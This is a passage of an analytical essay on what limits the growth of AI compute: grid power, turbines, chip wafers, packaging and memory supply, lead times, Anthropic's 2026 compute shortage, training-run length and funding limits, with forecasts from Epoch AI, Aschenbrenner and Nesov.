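Flexible use may work well for a one-gigawatt site near a strong part of the grid, but it doesn't add power lines. The spare capacity for 35 gigawatts is scattered across the country, so a developer would have to spread the cluster over many sites to use it.

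### Chips, packaging and memory

TSMC makes most advanced AI chips. It prints circuits on round slices of silicon called *wafers* and cuts the wafers into chips. It then joins each chip to stacks of *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which hold the model's numbers and deliver them to the chip quickly. This step is called *advanced packaging*, and TSMC's main process for it is CoWoS. A few other companies make the memory, and SK Hynix of South Korea was the leader in 2024.

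A 26-gigawatt cluster would contain about 31 million H100-equivalents if it had the same ratio of computing power to electricity as Colossus 2. Aschenbrenner's 100-gigawatt cluster would contain 100 million. He assumed about 35 H100s per wafer, so the smaller cluster would need about 0.9 million wafers and the larger one about 2.9 million. The table compares these needs with what suppliers can make.

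| Input | Yearly output | Time for a 26-gigawatt cluster | Time for a 100-gigawatt cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova's gas turbines | 20 gigawatts (planned rate for late 2026) | 21 months | 5 years |
| TSMC's most advanced wafers | 2.2 million (early 2024) | 5 months | 16 months |
| TSMC's CoWoS packaging | 1 million wafers (planned rate for late 2026) | 10 months | 33 months |

The wafer figure is Epoch AI's central estimate for TSMC's two most advanced processes at the time. The packaging figure starts from 33,000 to 35,000 wafers per month at the end of 2024 and applies TSMC's planned growth of 60% per year through 2026. It assumes that a wafer in packaging carries as many H100-equivalents as a wafer of chips, which is only roughly true. Newer chips provide more computing power per wafer, so the real times are probably somewhat shorter.

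Each of these lead times assumes that one customer takes the whole output. AI companies could take a larger share of ordinary wafers, because AI chips used only 5–10% of TSMC's advanced capacity in 2024, by Aschenbrenner's estimate. Most of the rest went into phones and computers. Epoch AI notes that Apple alone bought about 90% of the output of TSMC's newest process in 2023, and that Nvidia, with its high profit margins, could plausibly outbid Apple.

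AI chips already use most of the packaging and HBM that suppliers make, so producing more AI chips requires more packaging lines and memory factories. Packaging capacity has been fairly quick to expand. TSMC more than doubled its CoWoS capacity in 2024, although the new plants needed complex equipment from many vendors and specially trained staff.

Memory production was harder to expand. Output of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was on course to double or triple in 2024, but Epoch AI found that much of the increase came from converting factories that had made ordinary memory. Manufacturers can do this only while they have lines left to convert, and each conversion leaves less memory for phones and computers. One analyst firm expected HBM volume to grow 45% per year until 2028, whereas the computing power of the largest sites has been more than tripling each year.

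When Epoch AI wrote, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was nearly sold out until 2026. Memory was still scarce in 2026, which limited the number of AI chips and made each one more expensive. Memory made up about 63% of the chips' component cost, so a 10% increase in memory prices raises that cost by more than 6%.

If AI chips eventually take most of the advanced wafers as well, growth will depend on new chip factories. Edelman and Ho estimate that these take four to five years to reach full production, so a factory that TSMC approves at the end of 2026 would get there in about 2031. Aschenbrenner estimates that a very large factory, making 100,000 wafers per month, would cost around $20 billion. At 35 H100s per wafer, it could make about 42 million H100s per year. He thought the world would need dozens of such factories by 2030, but by his own figures, making 500 million H100-equivalents per year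 would take about 12, costing $240 billion. Memory, packaging and networking would also need large investments.

Every advanced factory also needs *extreme ultraviolet lithography* machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. The Dutch company ASML is their only maker and produces only dozens per year. The leading memory manufacturers use them too, so efforts to relieve the memory shortage compete with new chip factories for them.

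### Why suppliers expand cautiously

GE Vernova planned to raise its output by only a fifth by 2028, even though customers were queuing for five years. If it built enough capacity to fill all 130 gigawatts of its contracts in two years, it would then need 65 gigawatts of new orders every year to keep its factories busy. The whole US added an average of only 25 gigawatts of gas power per year in the 2000s. If demand from AI fell, the company would be left with idle factories and staff.

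Turbine and transformer makers also had little reason to keep spare capacity before the AI boom. As Aschenbrenner notes, US electricity generation grew by barely 5% in the decade before 2024.

Suppliers also profit from shortages. According to Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026) ("All financial targets met"), Siemens Energy more than doubled its profit margin to 12.4% in its 2026 financial year and announced an additional share buyback of up to €9 billion. That is a lot to return to shareholders while customers wait, although a company can buy back shares and expand at the same time.

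Manufacturers can shift some of the risk of expanding to customers by selling slot reservations. A customer who has paid for a place in the queue loses money by leaving it, which makes future demand more certain. GE Vernova's larger expansion plan followed a year in which its order book roughly doubled.

Chipmakers face the same choice with more expensive factories. TSMC forecast in 2024 that demand for AI servers would grow 50% per year for five years, while the chipmaker AMD expected 70% per year for data center chips. Aschenbrenner thought the biggest obstacle might be "TSMC not even trying". If TSMC builds for 50% growth and demand doubles every year, after three years demand will have grown eightfold and supply less than three and a half times, so TSMC will lose some sales. If it builds for doubling and demand grows 50% per year, after the same three years it will have more than twice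 the capacity it can sell, which is much worse for its shareholders.

### Epoch AI's 2024 limits, two years on

Epoch AI studied four things that might stop training runs from growing fourfold per year through 2030: power, chips, data and the time signals take to travel between chips. It expected power to be the first limit and chips the second, but thought neither would rule out a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030.

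The researchers estimated the power such a run would need by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which used 16,000 H100s and 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would take 5,000 times as much computation. But they expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to halve the power needed again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, leaving about 200 times the power of the Llama run, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

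| | Power available to one run in 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Single campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Many sites across the US | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | Not the limit (20–400 million H100-equivalents) | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |

Later evidence supports the estimate for a single campus. Colossus 2 had about 1.2 gigawatts of IT power in late 2026, and the largest sites for which Epoch AI has evidence would have a little over 2 gigawatts by the end of the decade. Developers have announced plans for 5 gigawatts.

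The estimate for many sites was too low. It assumed that US data centers would grow 15% per year, from 40 gigawatts to about 90 by 2030, and that ordinary computing would use 60 of those, leaving 30 for AI. AI had about 3 gigawatts in North America at the end of 2023, and on that path it would have had a little under 10 by the end of 2026. Forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic alone to have 10 to 12 by then, though some of that capacity is abroad.

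The study estimated that the best-supplied company would have about 8 gigawatts for a single training run in 2030. The researchers called their estimate conservative because they assumed that nobody would build power faster than utilities and independent analysts were forecasting at the time. Companies like xAI have since brought in their own turbines, and OpenAI has forecast a total capacity of more than 10 gigawatts in 2027.

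The study also expected power to become more expensive relative to chips. It estimated that paying for new gas plants with carbon capture would add about 20% to the cost of a developer's H100s, and that this would rise to 40% by 2030 because chips would get cheaper faster than they became energy-efficient. But Epoch AI has since found that the price of AI chips per watt has hardly changed, which would keep the added cost near 20%, or lower without carbon capture.

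The study's estimate for chips is still plausible. In the middle case, one lab could use 100 million H100-equivalents for training in 2030, or 80% of its stock of 125 million. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Its stock would have to grow 2.6-fold per year to reach 125 million by mid-2030, and it has recently grown about fourfold per year. The study correctly predicted that memory would be a tighter limit than wafers.

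It expected the other two limits, data and signal delays, to matter later. Text from the web might run short within about five years, but images, video and artificial data could extend the supply. Signal delays would not stop a run below about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is fifteen times the size of the run it projected for 2030.

### Which input runs short first

| Input | Time to get more | When it becomes a limit |
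|---|---|---|
| Grid power for one very large site | About 5 years to connect a new plant, 10 for a transmission line | Already |
| High-bandwidth memory | Sold out more than a year ahead in 2024 | Already |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years for a new order | Already, for plants due before 2031 |
| Advanced packaging | Capacity doubled within a year in 2024 | Whenever chip demand grows faster than about 60% per year |
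| Advanced wafers | 4–5 years for a new factory | About 2028 to 2030 |
| Natural gas | 1–2 years of drilling, plus pipelines | Probably after all the others |

The date for wafers is based on the assumptions that AI chips used 5–10% of TSMC's advanced capacity in 2024, that the number of wafers they need doubles every year, and that capacity grows 20% per year. AI chips would then use all of that capacity between late 2028 and 2030, or later if better designs get more computing power from each wafer.

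Analysts rank these limits differently, partly because they are considering different things. Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI both put power first in 2024, when they were thinking mainly about one very large training run. The evidence still supports that ranking for a cluster at a single site. At Hyperion, for example, the delay comes from unfinished power plants. For a lab's total computing power, memory now looks like the tighter limit. A company can place its chips wherever it finds a spare gigawatt, generate its own power or pay to move up the turbine queue, but it has no substitute for high-bandwidth memory, and most of the supply already goes to AI.

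There is less disagreement about which limits last longest. Suppliers can expand packaging and transformer production within about two years. New chip factories, turbines and transmission lines take four years or more, so decisions made in 2026 or later will add little capacity before 2030. A developer who wants 35 gigawatts of gas power by then must already have a place in the turbine queue or buy one from someone who does.

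## The argument that longer lead times slow the growth of compute

A long wait for equipment doesn't have to slow growth. If a turbine takes five years to arrive, a lab that orders a larger batch every year will still receive a larger batch every year, starting five years from now. Growth slows only if the lab can't or won't order that far ahead. In September 2025 Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that labs and their investors won't, because too much money is at stake. Their argument has three premises:

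1. Nobody knows how much revenue a much larger stock of compute will earn, so investors expand it in steps and check the results of each step before paying for the next.
2. Investors can't see the results of a step until the lab has built the data center, trained a model there and released it.
3. Larger steps take longer to build.

If all three are true, the steps come further and further apart, and compute grows more slowly even if every step pays off.

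In some economic models that leave out these waits, the best policy is to spend enormous sums at once. In GATE, for example, it is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, a result that Edelman and Ho consider dubious. They point out that the hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus cluster cost nearly $10 billion, so a thousandfold expansion would cost at least $10 trillion. Three tenfold expansions would reach the same size, but investors could stop after spending $100 billion or $1 trillion if revenue was disappointing.

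### How lead times grow with the investment

Edelman and Ho estimate the lead time at each level of investment from whatever takes a lab longest at that level.

| Lab's investment in compute | What the lab needs | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Purchased chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data center | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
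| $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new cutting-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

The short lead times are based on actual orders. Google's cloud service lets customers reserve chips between six hours and three days ahead, and Meta waited six months for 10,000 A100s. The estimate for a new factory adds time for permits and preparation to about three years of construction, which is what TSMC expected in Arizona. Environmental reviews of US projects took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, though Edelman and Ho expect them to be less of an obstacle now.

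Later evidence supports the estimate for very large data centers. GlobeSt (2026) reports that gigawatt-scale sites in Epoch AI's database take from just over a year to about 3.6 years. The estimate for power plants now looks too short, since a gas turbine ordered in late 2026 would arrive in about 2031.

Going from $30 million to $300 billion takes four tenfold increases, over which the lead time rises from almost nothing to about 4.5 years. Each tenfold increase therefore adds a little over a year, which Edelman and Ho round to one year. But near the end of their post, they treat 8 months as their estimate and call 4 months plausible.

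The new factory accounts for much of the increase. A line fitted to the other five rows rises by only about 9 months per tenfold increase. A single lab also probably wouldn't need a new factory for a $300 billion investment. At Epoch AI's prices, that sum buys about 8 gigawatts of data centers, which would hold roughly 9 million H100-equivalents if they got as much computing power per watt as Colossus 2. At 35 chips per wafer, they would take about 270,000 wafers, or an eighth of TSMC's yearly output of its most advanced wafers in early 2024. Edelman and Ho assumed the investment might involve tens or hundreds of millions of chips. New factories will matter sooner if several labs invest this much at once, but for one lab, 8 or 9 months per tenfold increase seems more realistic than a year.

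### From 2030 to 2035

Edelman and Ho start from $15 billion of compute at OpenAI in 2025, growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. A trillion dollars' worth is 67 times as much, which would take 5.3 years to reach at that rate. Counting from mid-2025, OpenAI would get there in late 2030.

Growth by a factor of 67 is 1.8 tenfold increases, so lead times would be 1.8 years longer by the end. Adding 1.8 years to the date once gives the second half of 2032, but Edelman and Ho forecast 2035. They write that the delays accumulate but don't give a formula.

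One calculation comes close to their date. Suppose that each 2.2-fold step took a year at the start, and that the lab finishes one step before it begins the next. A 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold increase (0.34 orders of magnitude), so each step takes 0.34 years longer than the one before:

*1 + 1.34 + 1.68 + 2.03 + 2.37 + (a third of 2.71) ≈ 9.3 years*

This gives late 2034. The delay is so long because every step adds extra time, not only the last one.

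The starting value matters about as much as the lead times. The $15 billion seems to be roughly what OpenAI was paying for compute in a year, not what the chips and data centers were worth. Edelman and Ho calculate the growth rate from annual payments of about $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025. The data centers that OpenAI was renting at the end of 2025 would have cost $50 billion to $70 billion to build. Starting from $60 billion at that date and growing at the same rate, their value would reach a trillion dollars in mid-2029 without longer lead times. With an extra year per tenfold increase, accumulated in the same way, it would reach a trillion in early 2031.

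### Why a lab doesn't order for the growth it expects

In February 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying as much compute as it could. Amodei had just said that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a data center" was probably one to three years away, and Patel thought such a system would be worth trillions of dollars.

Amodei replied that the revenue might lag the technology by a year or more, perhaps by as much as five years. Even if AI discovered cures for many diseases, companies would still have to test and manufacture the drugs. A lab has to order its compute before it knows how long the revenue will take to arrive, because data centers take a year or two to build or reserve.

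Amodei illustrated the risk with Anthropic's own growth. Its annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold per year. If that continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion per year at the end of 2027. To be ready, Anthropic would have to order $1 trillion of compute per year in advance, or $5 trillion over five years. If revenue grew only fivefold per year, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the yearly bill. Amodei said that even with revenue of $800 billion, "no hedge on earth" could save the company from bankruptcy. He preferred to order hundreds of billions of dollars of compute and accept that Anthropic might have to turn customers away.

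The example is extreme because the lab commits all of its expected revenue to compute. Elsewhere in the Patel interview, Amodei described a lab that pays $100 billion for compute, uses half of it to serve customers and earns $150 billion. That lab could lose a third of its expected sales before compute cost more than it earned. Anthropic was in a similar position in the third quarter of 2026, when compute cost 59% of its revenue. A lab with margins like these can safely order compute somewhat ahead of its sales.

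Longer lead times increase the possible error in a lab's revenue forecast. If revenue could grow either fivefold or tenfold per year, the two forecasts differ by a factor of 2 after one year, 4 after two years and more than 20 after four and a half. A cautious lab orders for something near the lower forecast, as Anthropic does with its 10th-percentile rule, so the earlier it has to order, the further it falls behind demand. Edelman and Ho's argument reaches the same conclusion, but in their version the lab waits instead of ordering less. The effect also ends once lead times stop lengthening. With a constant lead time, a cautious lab has less compute than it could use, but its compute can grow as fast as demand.

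Anthropic has good reason to be cautious because its customers have promised it far less than it has promised its suppliers. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little notice. In June 2026 it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. It has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. More of these contracts would make it safer to order compute years ahead.

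### What ordering too little cost Anthropic

Within weeks of the interview, Anthropic was short of compute. It had planned for tenfold growth in 2026, but in the first quarter its revenue and usage grew fast enough to multiply them by 80 in a year. "That is the reason we have had difficulties with compute," Amodei said in May (Fortune, 2026).

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that paying customers ran into usage limits and outages, and Anthropic tightened the limits at peak hours. For some visitors, its pricing page no longer offered Claude Code, its programming tool, on the $20-a-month plan. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, citing The Wall Street Journal, put the availability of Anthropic's service for software developers at 98.95%, against an industry standard of 99.99%. That is nearly eight hours of downtime a month instead of about four minutes. Some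 business customers left for OpenAI.

OpenAI used the shortage to promote its strategy. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* quotes an April memo in which OpenAI called compute "a product constraint" and said its lead was widening. Kim concludes that Altman was right to bet on more capacity. OpenAI wrote the memo for its investors, so it had an incentive to make its lead look important. It was also short of compute itself. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was closing its video app Sora to free chips for programming and business products.

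Anthropic solved part of the problem in May by renting Colossus 1. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that the company would get more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. In the same announcement, Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits on most paid plans and ended the peak-hour restrictions for individual subscribers. Epoch AI noted that Anthropic might be paying far more than the usual price.

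Anthropic therefore lost some customers, some reliability and a lot of money by ordering too little, but its annualized revenue still rose from $9 billion to a reported $65 billion by the end of July. Ordering far too much could have bankrupted it. This difference in harm supports Edelman and Ho's premise that buyers will be cautious. But Anthropic could recover quickly only because SpaceXAI was willing to rent it a large data center. If every company had ordered cautiously, there would have been no such site to rent, and the shortage would have lasted until someone built one.

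### Do labs really wait for results?

The 2035 date holds only if a lab finishes each expansion before it orders the next, but labs order several at once. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, it already had an agreement with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts, with nearly 1 gigawatt due by the end of 2026. It also had an agreement with Google and Broadcom for 5 gigawatts starting in 2027. Anthropic signed for the 2027 capacity before it could know what the 2026 capacity would earn.

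Labs also get information sooner than the argument assumes. Large data centers open one building at a time, so the first building can earn revenue before the last one opens. Labs also see every day how much customers will pay for existing models. Edelman and Ho concede that investors might learn to predict returns before a model is released, for example from tests that better reflect the model's economic value.

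If a lab keeps ordering on its old schedule, each order is delayed only by the increase in lead times, and the delays don't add up from one order to the next. The table compares the dates when OpenAI's compute would be worth a trillion dollars, using Edelman and Ho's starting value of $15 billion and 2.2-fold growth.

| Extra lead time per tenfold increase | Lab waits for each step to finish | Lab overlaps its orders |
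|---|---|---|
| None | Late 2030 | Late 2030 |
| 4 months | Early 2032 | Mid-2031 |
| 8 months | Mid-2033 | Early 2032 |
| 12 months | Late 2034 | Second half of 2032 |

Anthropic's contracts suggest that labs do something in between. Its commitments total $900.9 billion, about 13 times its annual revenue, but the amount due in the first twelve months is about equal to that revenue. The company orders years ahead and needs growth to make the later payments, but it could make the first year's payments without growing further if it cut its other costs.

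### Can anyone shorten the waits?

xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, while Edelman and Ho give one to two years as typical for a project of that size. It is the best example of how much a determined builder can speed up, but xAI had an existing building to refit, and the first chips at Colossus 2 took about twice as long. Faster construction also does nothing to speed up the delivery of turbines or chips.

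For a single lab, renting chips that other companies already have is even faster. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so they can grow faster than the industry by taking over capacity from others. If they start with 20% and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Edelman and Ho forecast one lab's stock of compute, but their table leaves out this way of expanding it. A lab could use it to keep growing quickly for several years despite longer construction times, until the industry's total output limited it.

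A government could remove the need to wait for revenue by paying for the whole expansion up front, as in the "AI Manhattan Project" that Edelman and Ho mention. It could also speed up permits. If a new chip factory took only the three years needed for construction, each tenfold increase in investment would add about 9 months to the lead time instead of a year. Companies can save some of this time themselves by applying for permits before they have the money to build. Nobody has good evidence on how much time extra spending can save.

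Automation might eventually help too, if robots could build data centers or AI could design them faster. Edelman and Ho call this very speculative. Automation would also have to speed up the suppliers' own factories, since just getting the equipment to upgrade a chip factory takes 12 to 18 months.

### Growth since the forecast

Compute has grown faster than Edelman and Ho expected. At the rate they projected, OpenAI's compute spending would reach $35 billion in 2026, but the company planned to spend $50 billion. Anthropic's spending has quadrupled each year, though higher rental prices account for some of the recent increase. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024, and the computing power of the Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number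 of TPUs shipped rose by about 65%, and the newer ones were more powerful.

These figures show that the 2.2-fold growth rate was too low, but they are weak evidence about lead times. In the calculation that reproduces the 2035 date, the first step still takes a year. By the end of 2026, longer lead times would have made OpenAI's compute stock only about 10% smaller than on the old trend. Before Edelman and Ho published their forecast, companies had also ordered much of the capacity that opened in 2026.

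OpenAI's plans are more informative, and they show growth slowing. Its capacity roughly tripled in each of 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI calculates that capacity will have grown about 2.5 times per year since 2025 if it reaches 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, which is one reading of the company's internal forecast. The investor memo that Kim obtained gives a target of 30 gigawatts by 2030. Getting there from 12 gigawatts would require growth of only 36% per year if the target is for the end of 2030, or 58% if it is for the start.

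But at Epoch AI's prices, data centers with 30 gigawatts of capacity would cost $0.8 trillion to $1.1 trillion. If OpenAI carried out the plan, it would have about a trillion dollars' worth of compute in 2030, despite the slowdown and five years before Edelman and Ho's date. In April 2026, OpenAI had identified only 8 of the 30 gigawatts, and a source told Kim that the company knew where it could get another 14.

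Amodei expected no slowdown for the industry as a whole. He told Patel that companies were building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and that the amount was tripling every year, which would bring it to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. Companies would then be adding nearly two thirds of average US electricity production in a single year. He worked out the figure in his head, and the queue for gas turbines alone makes it very unlikely.

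The delay at Meta's Hyperion, where buildings will be finished before the power plants they need, fits the premise that larger projects take longer. But a lab can also build many smaller sites, so a slowdown at its largest site doesn't have to slow the growth of its total compute.

The size of training runs is an even worse test, because labs can keep enlarging them for a while by giving training a larger share of their chips. OpenAI used only about 5% of its compute for final training runs in 2025, so it could raise that share considerably. A record-breaking run in 2027 would therefore be compatible with Edelman and Ho's argument.

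The evidence so far suggests that a trillion-dollar compute stock is more likely in the early 2030s than in 2035. The 2035 date depends on a low starting value, a growth rate that labs have since exceeded, and the assumption that labs wait for each expansion to finish. Growth is still likely to slow toward the end of the decade, as OpenAI's target implies.

### How much a slowdown would delay AI progress

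*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much AI progress would slow if compute grew more slowly. It measures progress by the *time horizon*, a metric from the evaluation group METR. The time horizon is how long people take to do the software tasks that AI can complete with a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

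In their model, the time horizon depends on the computation used for training and on the quality of the algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments that also need computation. Since both the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at steady exponential rates, the model implies a simple relationship:

*future growth of time horizon = past growth of time horizon × (future growth of compute ÷ past growth of compute)*

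The growth rates here are logarithmic, so if compute takes twice as long to double, the time horizon does too.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to a 2025 forecast of OpenAI's spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of in 2029 as on the old trend. Completing them 80% of the time would be delayed by seven years. This delay is longer because more of the progress needed for 80% would have to happen after the slowdown.

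Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members used the same algorithms but different amounts of computation. The time horizon rose with computation at a similar rate in both families, though the gains shrank somewhat for the largest models. They don't consider this evidence decisive.

The projection of long delays also depends on the assumption that only compute limits the discovery of better algorithms. If AI systems could do much of the research themselves and find improvements with fewer experiments, progress could continue at its old pace, or speed up, while compute grew more slowly.

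## Other arguments that the growth must slow

Compute growth could slow even if data centers took no longer to build than they do now. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the industry's total, which can continue only until the two companies use most of that total.

### The labs' share of the world's compute

In an example that Josh You of Epoch AI gave in May 2026, the two labs' share of the world's compute rises from 20% to about 80% within five years, because their compute quadruples each year while the world's only triples. The share after *t* years is:

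*share = starting share × (labs' yearly growth ÷ world's yearly growth)ᵗ*

Once the share is that high, the labs can grow little faster than total supply.

Supply may be growing more slowly than in his example. According to Epoch AI, new chip capacity has grown 2.5-fold per year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at 2.5-fold per year, the world's total capacity will eventually grow at that rate too. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the apparent slowdown may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

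Slower growth in supply limits the labs' growth sooner. The table assumes a 20% share in May 2026 and fourfold yearly growth at the two labs.

| Growth of world compute | Labs reach 60% | Labs reach 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times per year | Early 2030 | End of 2031 |
| 2.5 times per year | Autumn 2028 | Autumn 2029 |

The 60% column is more realistic because other users won't give up their chips easily. Cloud customers hold much of the capacity under long contracts. Meta uses AI chips to choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram, and credits this system with much of a 30% rise in time spent on Instagram videos.

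Once the labs can no longer increase their share of the industry's compute, their own compute can quadruple each year only if the industry's does. A dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year, so the industry would have to triple its spending annually. You's estimate starts from perhaps $1 trillion of capital expenditure in 2027, and tripling that each year gives $27 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of the world's current output. He thinks growth like this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

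You doesn't expect AI progress to stall abruptly, however. If spending stopped growing right after a year in which the world's compute had tripled, companies would still be adding chips, and better ones each year, so total compute would grow by a factor of about 1.9 in the next year and 1.6 in the year after.

Counting H100-equivalents may also understate what new chips can do. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

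The labs could probably each acquire a trillion dollars' worth of compute before this limit stopped them, so it matters more for growth beyond that. If the industry spends $1 trillion in 2026 and raises that by 70% per year, as hyperscalers have been doing, it will have spent $5.6 trillion by the end of 2028. Two labs with a trillion dollars' worth of compute each would need about 36% of that. Even if spending stayed at $1 trillion per year, they would need 40% of the total spent by the end of 2030.

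### How long a training run can usefully last

Developers have also increased training computation by running their chips for longer. Epoch AI's *Training compute decomposition* finds that computation for the largest models has grown by a factor of about 4.2 per year since 2018. The number of chips grew by a factor of 1.7 per year, the length of runs by 1.5 and the speed of each chip by 1.4. Longer runs therefore account for about a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale. For leading language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates that runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 per year.

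A developer can't gain from this forever, because a competitor that starts later gets better chips and better training methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, consider a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline. If it starts early, it can use its chips for longer. If it waits, each dollar buys more computing power, and each calculation teaches the model more. The useful computation that it gets by the deadline is proportional to:

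*L × e⁻ᵍᴸ*

Here *L* is the length of the run in years and *g* is the yearly rate at which chips and methods improve, on a logarithmic scale. The result is largest when *L* equals 1 ÷ *g*.

Epoch AI estimates that each year a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power and better methods make each calculation worth three times as much. The natural logarithms of these numbers are 0.30 and 1.10, so *g*, their sum, is 1.40 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

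A run slightly longer than the best length achieves almost as much. By the same formula, a 12-month run achieves only 6% less than an 8.6-month run that ends on the same day. An 18-month run achieves 30% less, and a two-year run achieves less than half as much.

Rising budgets could shorten the best length for a training run, since a developer that waits to start also has more money to spend. With the slower rates of progress that Sevilla and colleagues assumed in 2022, rising budgets cut the best length from 1.2 years to 6.5 months. But a developer has less reason to wait if it can add newly bought chips during a run. In that case, the best length is 10.2 months, according to a calculation that Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026.

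If runs keep lengthening at the present rate, they will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. An Epoch AI researcher made a simpler extrapolation from the 90 days that large runs had recently taken, and projected that runs would not last nine months until around the end of the decade.

Developers don't plan their runs this way. In *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a student mentored by Epoch AI researchers examined 95 past runs. On average, the runs used chips that were two and a half years old and gave about half as much computing power per dollar as the best available. New chips come out only every year or two, so waiting a few months often brings no better hardware. Developers can also keep using their chips after a run, so buying them shortly before the deadline is less wasteful.

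The Epoch AI researcher replied that developers mostly weigh the gains from further training against the attention and customers they lose by releasing late. The researcher still expected few runs to last much more than a year, which is consistent with the student's sample, where the longest run took six months.

If runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, training computation will grow by a factor of about 2.8 per year instead of 4.2. To keep the old pace, developers would have to multiply the number of chips per run by 2.6 each year instead of 1.7, so the limit on run length is a reason to build larger clusters. For a while, they could get the extra chips by giving final runs a larger share of their compute. The limit doesn't change Aschenbrenner's cost projection, because he already assumed runs would stay about as long as GPT-4's.

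The limit on the length of training runs would also loosen if progress slowed. If better methods only doubled the value of each calculation every year, the best length for a run would be about 12 months.

### Funding without a transformative return

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, argued in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) that developers would run out of money. He calculated that computing power would grow about 160-fold, or 3.55 times per year, between the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022 and the one planned at Stargate Abilene for 2026. The cost of the largest training systems was rising by a factor of 2.35 per year, from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026.

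At that rate a training system would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030. He thought nobody would pay the 2030 price unless AI had become far more capable by then. If budgets stopped growing, computing power would grow only about 1.4 times per year, as chips got cheaper. The 2,000-fold growth he expected between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 years to repeat. He also expected developers to run short of natural text to train on at about the same time.

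Nesov's $770 billion is within the $450 billion to $830 billion that Aschenbrenner's assumptions imply for 2030. They extended nearly the same trend, but Aschenbrenner treated the result as a forecast, while Nesov took it as a sign that the trend would break.

One commenter on Nesov's post thought that Nvidia's profit margins would mostly disappear, making data centers 30–60% cheaper. The counterargument was that a one-time saving of 60% would take less than three years off the 22 years. The conclusion of another exchange was that the largest AI companies would slowly get richer even without a breakthrough, so computing power would grow by a factor of about 1.55 per year and the second 2,000-fold increase would come around 2045.

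Revenue growth in 2026 is a stronger counterargument. OpenAI and Anthropic now have combined revenue of about $118 billion per year, and hyperscalers are spending several times that on data centers, so a $140 billion system in 2028 no longer looks borderline affordable.

Even a $770 billion cluster might not require AI to transform the economy. A lab that spends the same share of its revenue on compute as Anthropic does would need revenue of $300 billion to $350 billion per year to pay for it. Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion per year, and would reach the top of that range in about four years if it grew 50% annually. Companies with that much revenue already exist, though they are among the largest in the world. But OpenAI's revenue was flat in the autumn of 2026, so even this much growth isn't assured.

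Nesov's argument is harder to answer for the years after 2030. On the same trend, a system in 2032 would cost about $4 trillion and require at least $1.6 trillion in annual revenue. No company has sales close to that. AI would probably have to take over a noticeable part of the world's paid work, which is worth tens of trillions of dollars per year in total. If it did, it could raise output enough to pay for further growth, but investors would have to commit much of the money before they saw the higher output.

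Nesov has since projected a milder slowdown. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), he expects the largest pre-training runs to use 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028 and 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031. Compute would grow 3.9 times per year until 2028 and 2.2 times per year afterwards, rather than 1.4. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, he suggests that training the 2031 model might take 10 gigawatts of computing capacity. At Epoch AI's prices, the cluster would cost about $380 billion.

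### A forecast from 2022 that growth had to slow

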